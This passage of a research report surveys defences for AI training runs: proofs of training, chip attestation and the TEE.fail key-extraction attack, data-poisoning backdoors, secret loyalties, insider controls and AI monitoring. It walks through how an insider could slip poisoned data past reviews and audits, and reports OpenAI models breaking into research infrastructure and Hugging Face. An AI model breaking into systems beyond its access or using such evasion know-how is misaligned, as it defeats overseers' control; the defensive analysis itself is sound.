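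A sum of 1,024 terms needs ten variables instead of one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the protocol then takes ten rounds. In each round, the verifier replaces one variable with a random number, which halves the number of terms left. To check a whole matrix at once, the verifier also picks a random "row" u and "column" v, which mix all the entries together. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, base their check on the relation

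C(u, v) = sum over w of A(u, w) × B(w, v)

where A, B and C are the functions made from the three matrices.

In the last step, the verifier needs the values of A and B at a random point, and these depend on every entry of the matrices. The prover therefore commits to the matrices in advance, using a commitment that lets it later prove the value at one point without revealing the rest.

The same method covers most of a training step. For a layer with inputs X and weights W, where G is the gradient that arrives from the next layer and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, the step consists of

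```
forward pass:      outputs             =  X × W
backward pass:     gradient passed on  =  G × Wᵀ
                   weight gradient     =  Xᵀ × G
update:            new W               =  W − η × weight gradient
```

Between these multiplications, a language model also applies functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. For these the prover shows that every input and output it used appears in a public table. It does this by proving that, for a random number β,

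sum over the values used of 1/(β + value) = sum over the table of count/(β + entry)

where "count" is the number of times the computation used that entry. If the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the computation used 2, 2 and 3, both sides are 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3). If it had used 5, the left side would contain 1/(β + 5), which no entry in the table can match.

### Kaizen and zkDL

The first proofs of neural network training with millions of weights appeared in 2023 and 2024. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved the training of a simple network with ten million weights on a single GPU. Its main idea is that although training has to go through the layers and steps in sequence, the proof does not. Once the prover has committed to all the intermediate values, it can prove similar operations from different layers and steps together. Proving steps one at a time took 6.2 seconds per step,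 and combining 1,024 steps reduced this to 0.86 seconds per step.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system in which each new proof also verifies the previous one. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run so far, and neither its size nor the time needed to check it grows with the number of steps.

| | zkDL | Kaizen |
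|---|---|---|
| Network | 10 million weights, fully connected | 10 million weights, VGG-11 (an image classifier) |
| Examples per step | 64 | 16 |
| Time to prove one step | 0.86 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Size of the evidence | about 8.7 kB per step | 1.36 MB for the whole run |
| Time to check | 0.19 seconds per step | 0.1 seconds for the whole run |

Proving 1,000 steps would take Kaizen about 15 days and zkDL about 14 minutes, though these times are not directly comparable because the networks differ. But for a million steps, zkDL's evidence would be nearly 9 gigabytes and take more than two days to check, while Kaizen's would still be 1.36 megabytes.

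### Proofs for language models

Liao and colleagues were the first to prove fine-tuning steps for large language models, with up to 13 billion weights. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small add-on matrices. Because the original weights don't change, the prover can commit to them once and reuse that commitment at every step.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured this system, by then called VeriLoRA, on a single GPU. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens of text, proving one step took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as the step itself, and checking the proof took 40 seconds. With 64 tokens, proving took 5,000 times as long as the step. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues, who designed Verde, had put the overhead of such proofs at 10,000 times or more, which still fits the measurements for training.

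*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step and a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes covering all the steps. The paper doesn't give the model's size, so this speed can't be compared with VeriLoRA's.

Proofs are slow partly because GPUs are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems compute with 256-bit integers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of the 7-billion-weight model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes, so the prover has to process one layer at a time.

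Proofs that a finished model produced a certain output have improved faster. In 2024, zkLLM needed about 0.39 seconds per token to prove the output of a model with 13 billion weights. In 2026, the company Attestable reported 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights. Its method uses 8-bit integers, which suit both the model and the proof.

Specialised chips could speed up proving too, but Xia and colleagues found that only three of the twenty hardware designs they reviewed had been tested on neural networks. They also note that speeding up one part of a proof has limited benefit, because the other parts then take up most of the time. One design made the sum-check part eight times as fast but the whole proof at most 1.64 times as fast.

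### What a proof of a large run would cost

A rough estimate for a run like Microsoft's, with 8,192 GPUs for three weeks, multiplies the length of the run by the slowdown:

| Slowdown | Basis | Time to prove the run on the same cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | reported by VeriLoRA's developers | 57 years |
| 11,100 | measured by Xia and colleagues | 640 years |
| 500,000 | an estimate for frontier training from 2025 | 29,000 years |

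The last figure comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), as cited in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

The calculation assumes that the work spreads perfectly across the cluster and that the slowdown for fine-tuning on one GPU also applies to pretraining on thousands. The second assumption is probably too optimistic, because pretraining changes every weight at every step and the prover would have to recommit to all of them each time. For VeriLoRA's models, the one-off commitment took between 156 and 554 seconds.

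Proving only a random sample of steps doesn't solve the problem. At an 11,100-fold slowdown, proving one step in 10,000 would take slightly more computation than the training run itself. In a run of 224,000 steps, the sample would contain about 22 steps. If an attacker had falsified 250 steps, the sample would include at least one of them only about 2 percent of the time. An auditor could replay every step with the same amount of computation.

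### Proving the result instead of the training

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of this overhead by proving how well a checkpoint performs rather than how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts, such as its average loss or the result of a safety test. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. For a 512-token text, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

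This would stop a company from testing one model and releasing another. It would do little against a backdoor, since the auditor's texts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Even a fast proof of training might not apply to the weights that the GPUs produced. Proof systems calculate exactly, with whole numbers, whereas GPUs round after nearly every operation, so existing systems convert the model to whole numbers and prove that version of the computation. The difference between the two versions may be negligible for a single answer, but in training it grows from step to step, as small differences do in replays.

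Simply allowing a small error in each check would create a loophole. In the sum-check example, the true and false functions differ by

(5 + 7x + 2x²) − (6 + 6x + 2x²) = x − 1

With exact arithmetic, the true and false functions agree only at x = 1. If the verifier tolerates an error of 0.1, the false function passes at any point between 0.9 and 1.1. A dishonest prover could also use the tolerance to shrink a large error a little in each round until it is small enough to pass.

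Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, closed this loophole for computations made of many layers of additions and multiplications. Their proof shows that the claimed output is close to the exact one, even though both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. Part of their method is to pick the random points from the complex unit circle, where they could bound how often a false function comes close to the true one. They also set each layer's tolerance by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output almost always leads to a detectable error further on.

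This theoretical result would be hard to apply to a whole training run. The verifier is guaranteed to accept an honest result only if the result's error is much smaller than the error the proof rules out. In Das and colleagues' bound, the number of extra digits of precision this requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A training run has hundreds of thousands of steps in sequence, each with many layers, and GPUs often use 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits.

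Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the GPU's own arithmetic instead, including the rounding. The proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checks that the GPU rounded correctly, which takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. To keep this affordable, the proof covers only randomly chosen entries:

1. Before the run, the trainer commits to the data, starting weights and a description of the training step.
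2. During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and devices on the network record what the machines send one another.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries. The trainer repeats the step on ordinary GPUs and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the earlier commitments.

If a verifier checks 4,605 random entries of a matrix, a prover who falsified 1 percent of the matrix escapes detection with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Changes to fewer entries are much harder to catch. If an attacker alters one entry in a million, the same sample finds it less than 0.5 percent of the time.

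Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs give identical results every time. They expect a working prototype to take about three years. They list 13 open problems and consider proving the backward pass the riskiest. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, models that use only some of their weights for each token, or traffic between GPUs in the same machine.

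The proposal is essentially a replay audit in which a proof replaces the auditor's own computation. That is useful when the auditor must not see the weights, or when outsiders want evidence that the check took place. Replay is simpler if a trusted group can work with the weights in an isolated room. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes evaluation in isolated facilities its tentative "plan A" and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B", in case they mature. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

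### How a chip can vouch for its software

Attested hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from a chip. The chip provides a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program can run without interference from the machine's other software, including the operating system.

The protection starts with measured boot. When the machine starts, a small program built into the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on. At each stage, the chip updates a single value:

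new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next program)

Changing any program in the chain changes the final measurement, and software that loads later can't undo this. The hardware also encrypts the protected program's memory and its connections to other protected chips, so an administrator can't read the data in either.

Attestation lets somebody elsewhere check the measurement:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
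2. The chip signs this number and its measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

An ordinary attestation identifies the software but not the data it processes. An attacker could feed poisoned documents to an approved training program without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the program itself can hash its inputs and outputs and have the chip sign them too:

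signature(code, data, settings, weights before, weights after)

If the "weights before" in each statement match the "weights after" in the previous one, the statements form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model. An auditor can compare the data fingerprints with the training specification. But Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer can show only that data came from a certain source, not that it is correct.

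### Attestation across a training cluster

Every machine that contributes to the gradient needs this protection, because one unprotected machine in AllReduce could falsify the average. The GPUs must therefore check one another's attestations before training and protect everything they exchange.

Encrypting the data sent between GPUs can slow training a lot when the chips don't have fast encryption built into their connections. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that with four protected GPUs, a training step took eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. The GPUs had to encrypt and authenticate every piece of the gradient they passed on, and the number of exchanges grows with the number of GPUs.

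Newer hardware should reduce this overhead. According to Nvidia, its Blackwell chips also protect the direct connections between GPUs, and its Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A run like Microsoft's would fill more than a hundred such racks, so the network between racks would need protection as well.

A developer could also run the training on ordinary GPUs and use protected hardware only for the audit. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later recomputes randomly chosen parts inside a trusted execution environment. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 percent. For a model with 14 billion weights, it had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a developer could probably keep such records of a long pretraining run for only a short time.

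### Attacks by someone inside the data centre

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so they could recognise patterns and work out the secret keys that sign attestations.

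An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that approved software is running in a protected environment. The researchers showed that this also undermines the protection of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on a protected processor to manage them. Intel and AMD replied that their protections aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

For a training run, the danger depends on whether the insider has physical access to the machines. An engineer who can only log in can't attach a device to them, so attestation still makes secret changes to the software much harder. A technician who maintains the servers can attach a device, and may need to steal only one key to sign false statements about software that runs on a different computer.

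The developer can limit the damage by accepting attestations only from a fixed list of chips, each in a known place in the data centre. Seals, cameras and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone would make it harder to attach a device. Replaying random steps on separate machines would also help, because it can expose a false result even if the signature is forged.

Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer, which designs the chip and certifies its keys. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to international agreements, because only a few companies make the chips. They estimate that developing and deploying hardware specifically for verification would take six to ten years. A company that trains its models on Nvidia's chips has less reason to object to trusting the manufacturer, on which it already depends.

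### What a valid proof or attestation leaves unexamined

Both methods show that a machine performed the declared computation. They do not check whether the declared data, loss or code is harmful, so a malicious specification passes. They can also show that the trainer used random numbers supplied by an auditor, which rules out the backdoors described earlier that are hidden in the training run's random numbers.

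The evidence also covers only what happens after the first cryptographic commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) found no system that covered the whole path from raw data to a model's answers. The largest gap was in data preparation, where developers collect, filter and convert documents. If an insider added poisoned text at that stage, before anyone committed to the dataset, the proof of training would still be valid.

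A proof can also establish less than people assume. Xia and colleagues cite the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a company builds a model with the promised architecture and number of weights but chooses the weights so that most of the model does nothing. The proof is still valid, but customers in effect get a much smaller model.

Finally, the proofs depend on the people who write the software that creates and checks them. Xia and colleagues tested a revised version of zkLLM and found that the proof still passed after they changed only the values of the model's weights, because the code did not connect those values to the claim it was proving. This flaw in research software was accidental, but an insider who maintains a company's verification code could introduce a similar one on purpose, and every later proof would pass.

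## How AI developers protect training runs in practice

AI developers protect training mainly with ordinary security. They restrict who can change things, require a second person's approval, check signatures on files and keep logs. Anthropic has described its measures in a series of public documents. It introduced many of these measures to stop people from stealing a finished model, and some do little to prevent someone from altering one.

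### Controls against theft

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls that the company put in place for the release of Claude Opus 4. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so a thief would need a long time to copy it out, and the company would have time to notice. The limit does not keep out poisoned data, because it applies only to outgoing data. Even if it applied to incoming data, it would do little to stop poisoning. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues come to about 1.7 megabytes of text, which would get through in about two seconds under a limit that stretched the theft of the weights to 30 days.

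Other controls help against both threats. Anyone who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a written reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to certain code, and some changes need extra reviews. Anthropic applies these code rules to repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, but doesn't mention data mixtures or loss functions in this context. It also requires outside companies that host its models to check the integrity of their systems and guard against their own insiders.

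The standard behind these controls excludes the people best placed to tamper with a run. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, meaning those without even temporary access to systems that process the weights. An employee who has such access, or can request it, counts as a sophisticated insider and is out of scope. This presumably includes most engineers who run the training. They still have to follow the access rules, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the rules would stop them. Anthropic broadened the exclusion in May 2025, according to its web page on safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

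### Newer goals for training

Anthropic has since widened its aims. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. By January 2027, the company wants central records of all its critical AI development, along with AI systems that search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. One stated purpose is to ensure that nobody has manipulated the training. By July 2027, it wants to have made most of a long list of security improvements, which should harden model training among other things. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

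A finished Anthropic project protects models after training. It produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers might break in and modify a trained model, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve them. While building the prototype, engineers began signing all the text that models send and receive inside the company, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault. Checking outputs against the approved weights could reveal that someone had swapped the model, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor planted during training, because the backdoor would already be in those weights.

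Anthropic has also stopped routinely checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic reports that the check found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and that a later rerun on a sample again found nothing. Stopping makes sense given the check's original purpose, but the results are weak evidence that nobody has poisoned the data. If 250 of a million examples were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 22 percent chance of containing at least one of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. According to NDTV, Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be especially difficult to catch.

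### RAND's security levels

The best-known standard in this field also concerns theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of protection, based on interviews with security and AI experts. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its measures that also helps against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | only the most trivial | logins that require more than a password |
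| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | secure software development standards |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | frequent comparison of systems with a trusted reference copy |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | logs protected by hardware |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | software only from in-house developers or extremely reliable suppliers |

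RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the highest of its five security levels. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the highest, especially about measures that would slow research.

RAND acknowledges that integrity matters but leaves it out of its report, which concentrates on protecting model weights. Its reasons for that focus also show why training is harder to protect. Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights, so a company can put them behind a narrow interface that makes copying difficult. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, over which the company has less control. And during a run, the training software has to change the weights at every step, so the company can't simply lock them away.

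Banerjee and Aarne wrote that integrity had no equivalent of RAND's framework, which maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance on defences. They want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidance covering the whole development of an AI system. NIST already publishes general guidance on secure software development and a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and Anthropic draws on both.

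Newer work partly fills the gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts the NIST catalogue to the data centres of leading AI developers, with 43 controls in ten groups. It is meant to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard covers integrity as well as secrecy, and the things it says companies have to protect include inputs that someone could use to poison a model. However, the first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants are helping to develop an SL5 standard, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and security researchers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on theft, proposes a national programme that also addresses malicious modification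 and sabotage.

These efforts extend RAND's highest security level to cover tampering. They don't yet define a series of security levels for training, with requirements for who may change a data mixture or how auditors should check a checkpoint.

### Following one change to a data mixture

Suppose an engineer at a company with all the usual controls wants to add 1,000 poisoned conversations to a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000. The data mixture is a file that lists each source and how much of it to use.

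The engineer first needs permission to edit the data mixture. Under the principle of least privilege, each account can do only what its owner's work requires, so someone who maintains the web crawler can't access the fine-tuning data. An attacker on another team would have to steal a colleague's account or find an old permission that nobody had withdrawn. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warns that AI models are making such forgotten permissions easier to find. An AI agent should likewise have its own account with few permissions, instead of using those of the engineer who started it.

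This engineer does have permission and first tries to make the change secretly. The approved files are in write-once storage, which allows new versions but not changes to old ones. The engineer therefore leaves the stored files alone and replaces one on the training cluster shortly before the run. But two people have signed a list of the approved files' fingerprints, and the program that starts the run compares it with what the machines have loaded:

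```
source            approved    loaded
web text          7c1e…       7c1e…     match
code              04ab…       04ab…     match
conversations     e93d…       51f0…     MISMATCH → run does not start
```

The engineer could try to alter the program that makes this comparison. Reproducible builds help against that. Two teams separately compile the program from the same source code, and if the resulting files differ, at least one of the build systems has changed something. Comparing builds would also expose altered copies of a library such as PyTorch, which former colleagues allege in the ByteDance case, but not malicious lines in the source code that both teams use.

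The engineer then asks for approval through the official route. How much a second person helps depends partly on who chooses that person. Suppose 100 employees can change the mixture and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to sabotage it. The chance that at least one is willing is 63 percent. If a change needs a second person's approval and the engineer making it can choose the reviewer, the company is at risk when at least two employees are willing, and the chance of that is 26 percent. If the system picks the reviewer at random, a malicious engineer gets a willing accomplice only about 1 percent of the time.

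An honest reviewer can still approve a bad change. The reviewer sees one new line in the mixture file, perhaps with a reasonable explanation like "more examples of polite refusals". A reviewer who read 50 of the 100,000 conversations would have a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, and a well-disguised one would look normal. Banerjee and Aarne suggest further checks at this stage. The company can record every filter and conversion it applies to the data, so that investigators can trace an example back to its origin. It can also plant known malicious examples and see whether the filters catch them. If they don't, someone may have weakened the filters. Splitting the filters among several teams makes it harder for one insider to learn how to get past all of them, but it may also make the filters worse and gives more power to the few people who know the whole system.

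If the poisoned data gets through, the main evidence is the logs of who proposed the change, who approved it and what else those people have changed. The logs need to be on a separate system that the cluster's administrators can't edit, and a setting that turns off a control shouldn't also turn off its log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of harmful answers and the record of what the filters had flagged. Anthropic could find the affected conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. This incident concerned misuse of a model, not training, but one setting could disable the protection and logging of a training run in the same way.

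Insider-threat programmes try to identify potential attackers before they act. They usually combine background checks, monitoring for unusual access, and ways for colleagues to report concerns. Anthropic says that in 2024 it planned a programme to encourage such reports. In early 2026, it listed a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs as a possible project, but started two others instead. Insider-threat programmes also need to cover contractors. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the companies that supplied its contractors before April 2026.

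Background checks don't work for AI agents, so companies have to monitor what the agents do. Much of that monitoring relies on AI. According to its alignment blog, Anthropic uses its Claude models to watch other agents and assess newly trained models. Claude also helps review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If the same model writes and reviews a change, the review isn't really independent, because a backdoor or secret loyalty could affect both steps. Using another developer's model as the reviewer would reduce this problem. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* includes a closely related question that needs experiments: whether a backdoor survives when a developer trains the model further to be a safety classifier.

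### What each measure does against each attacker

The table compares these controls with the research methods. "Prevents" means the measure stops the attack if it works as intended, "limits" means it makes the attack harder or less effective, and "reveals" means it gives the developer a chance to notice the attack. The third column covers false results sent by a minority of machines. An insider may be an employee or an AI agent. A secret change is one that departs from the training specification, which includes any approved changes.

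| Measure | Outsider who places data | Attacker on some machines | Insider, secret change | Insider, approved change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | no help | limits | limits | limits |
| Approval by two people | no help | no help | limits | limits |
| Signed data, code and checkpoints | no help | no help | prevents | no help |
| Logs that administrators can't edit | no help | reveals | reveals | reveals |
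| Insider-threat programme (people only) | no help | limits | limits | limits |
| Data filters and records of origin | limits | no help | limits | limits |
| Robust averaging | no help | limits | no help | no help |
| Training many models that vote | limits | no help | limits | limits |
| Replaying parts of the run | no help | reveals | reveals | no help |
| Cryptographic proof of training | no help | reveals | reveals | no help |
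| Attested hardware | no help | limits | reveals | no help |
| Searching the finished model for backdoors | reveals | reveals | reveals | reveals |

The marks overstate how well these measures work. Signatures prevent a secret change only if the attacker can't alter the program that checks them. Logs reveal an attack on a machine only if the attack leaves traces, such as an unusual login. Voting helps only while the number of poisoned examples is small, and searches of the finished model miss many backdoors. None of the measures can prevent a harmful change that has gone through the official process.

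### Why the research methods are hard to find in practice

Overhead and lack of testing explain much of the gap between research and practice. Proofs and voting require far too much computation for a large pretraining run, and researchers have tested robust averaging mainly on much smaller models. Even ordinary security measures slow people down. Banerjee and Aarne think this is a reason companies don't adopt many of them, and they call for versions that researchers can use without much extra work.

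Developers' limited use of replay, which means repeating part of a training run to check it, seems to have more to do with their threat models than with computing time. Repeating 1 percent of Microsoft's run would take about five hours on its cluster, and ByteDance already repeats computations to find faulty chips. Much of the research on robust averaging and verification concerns organisations that don't trust one another's machines. A company that trains its own model controls most of the process and may see no reason to prove to itself that it followed its own plan. Its security team has also had a detailed framework for preventing theft since 2024, but nothing comparable for preventing tampering.

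Anthropic considered some of these technologies in early 2026. One candidate project was a study of whether it could use confidential computing, which relies on the protected hardware described earlier, throughout model development. Another was a trial in which researchers would work with models only through a controlled interface, even during training. Anthropic instead chose the check on model outputs and a small simulation of a highly secure research environment. Early discussions about that environment left the company sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but it has since built prototypes and plans to isolate some systems that run finished models.

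Secrecy makes it hard to know how large the gap really is. A company may replay parts of its runs without saying so, since a public description would help attackers. Anthropic removed parts of its roadmap from the public version partly for this reason. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, which may be necessary to coordinate the work but also lets a malicious employee see the details.

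### Ordinary security or independent verification first

Anthropic's own decisions support putting ordinary security first. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of its work on the highly secure environment by more than four months to concentrate on security improvements across the whole company. It expected these to improve safety more, because an attacker will look for the weakest point. Basic controls also protect against theft, outside hackers and honest mistakes. Verification depends on them too, because a replay audit is little use if an intruder can edit both the training software and the auditor's copy.

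The case for starting with verification is that the company's leaders control its ordinary security. An executive can approve an exception, replace a reviewer or order a change to the logging system. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that rules, market pressure and public scrutiny may work against open bias but not hidden bias, so developers need technical defences. It gives a possible example of favouritism, a publicly available model that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

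Once AI systems can do most AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, and that account for unauthorised changes to models. It also recommends security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

For a company mainly worried about an outside hacker or a single disgruntled employee, ordinary controls are the better first investment because they are cheaper than most research methods and cover more kinds of attack. But customers and governments can't tell from a list of controls whether the company's leaders have overridden them. Sending fingerprints of a run to an outside organisation would cost very little and would give customers and governments a record that the leaders couldn't rewrite later. There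 is no strong reason to postpone this until the other controls are complete.

Outside experts already examine some of the developers' safety work. After OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help find out what the models had done. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour independently. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of its risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

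Such reviews don't necessarily test the integrity of training. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model's first weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about a model that might misbehave on its own, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor, because the backdoor's owner may not have used the trigger yet.
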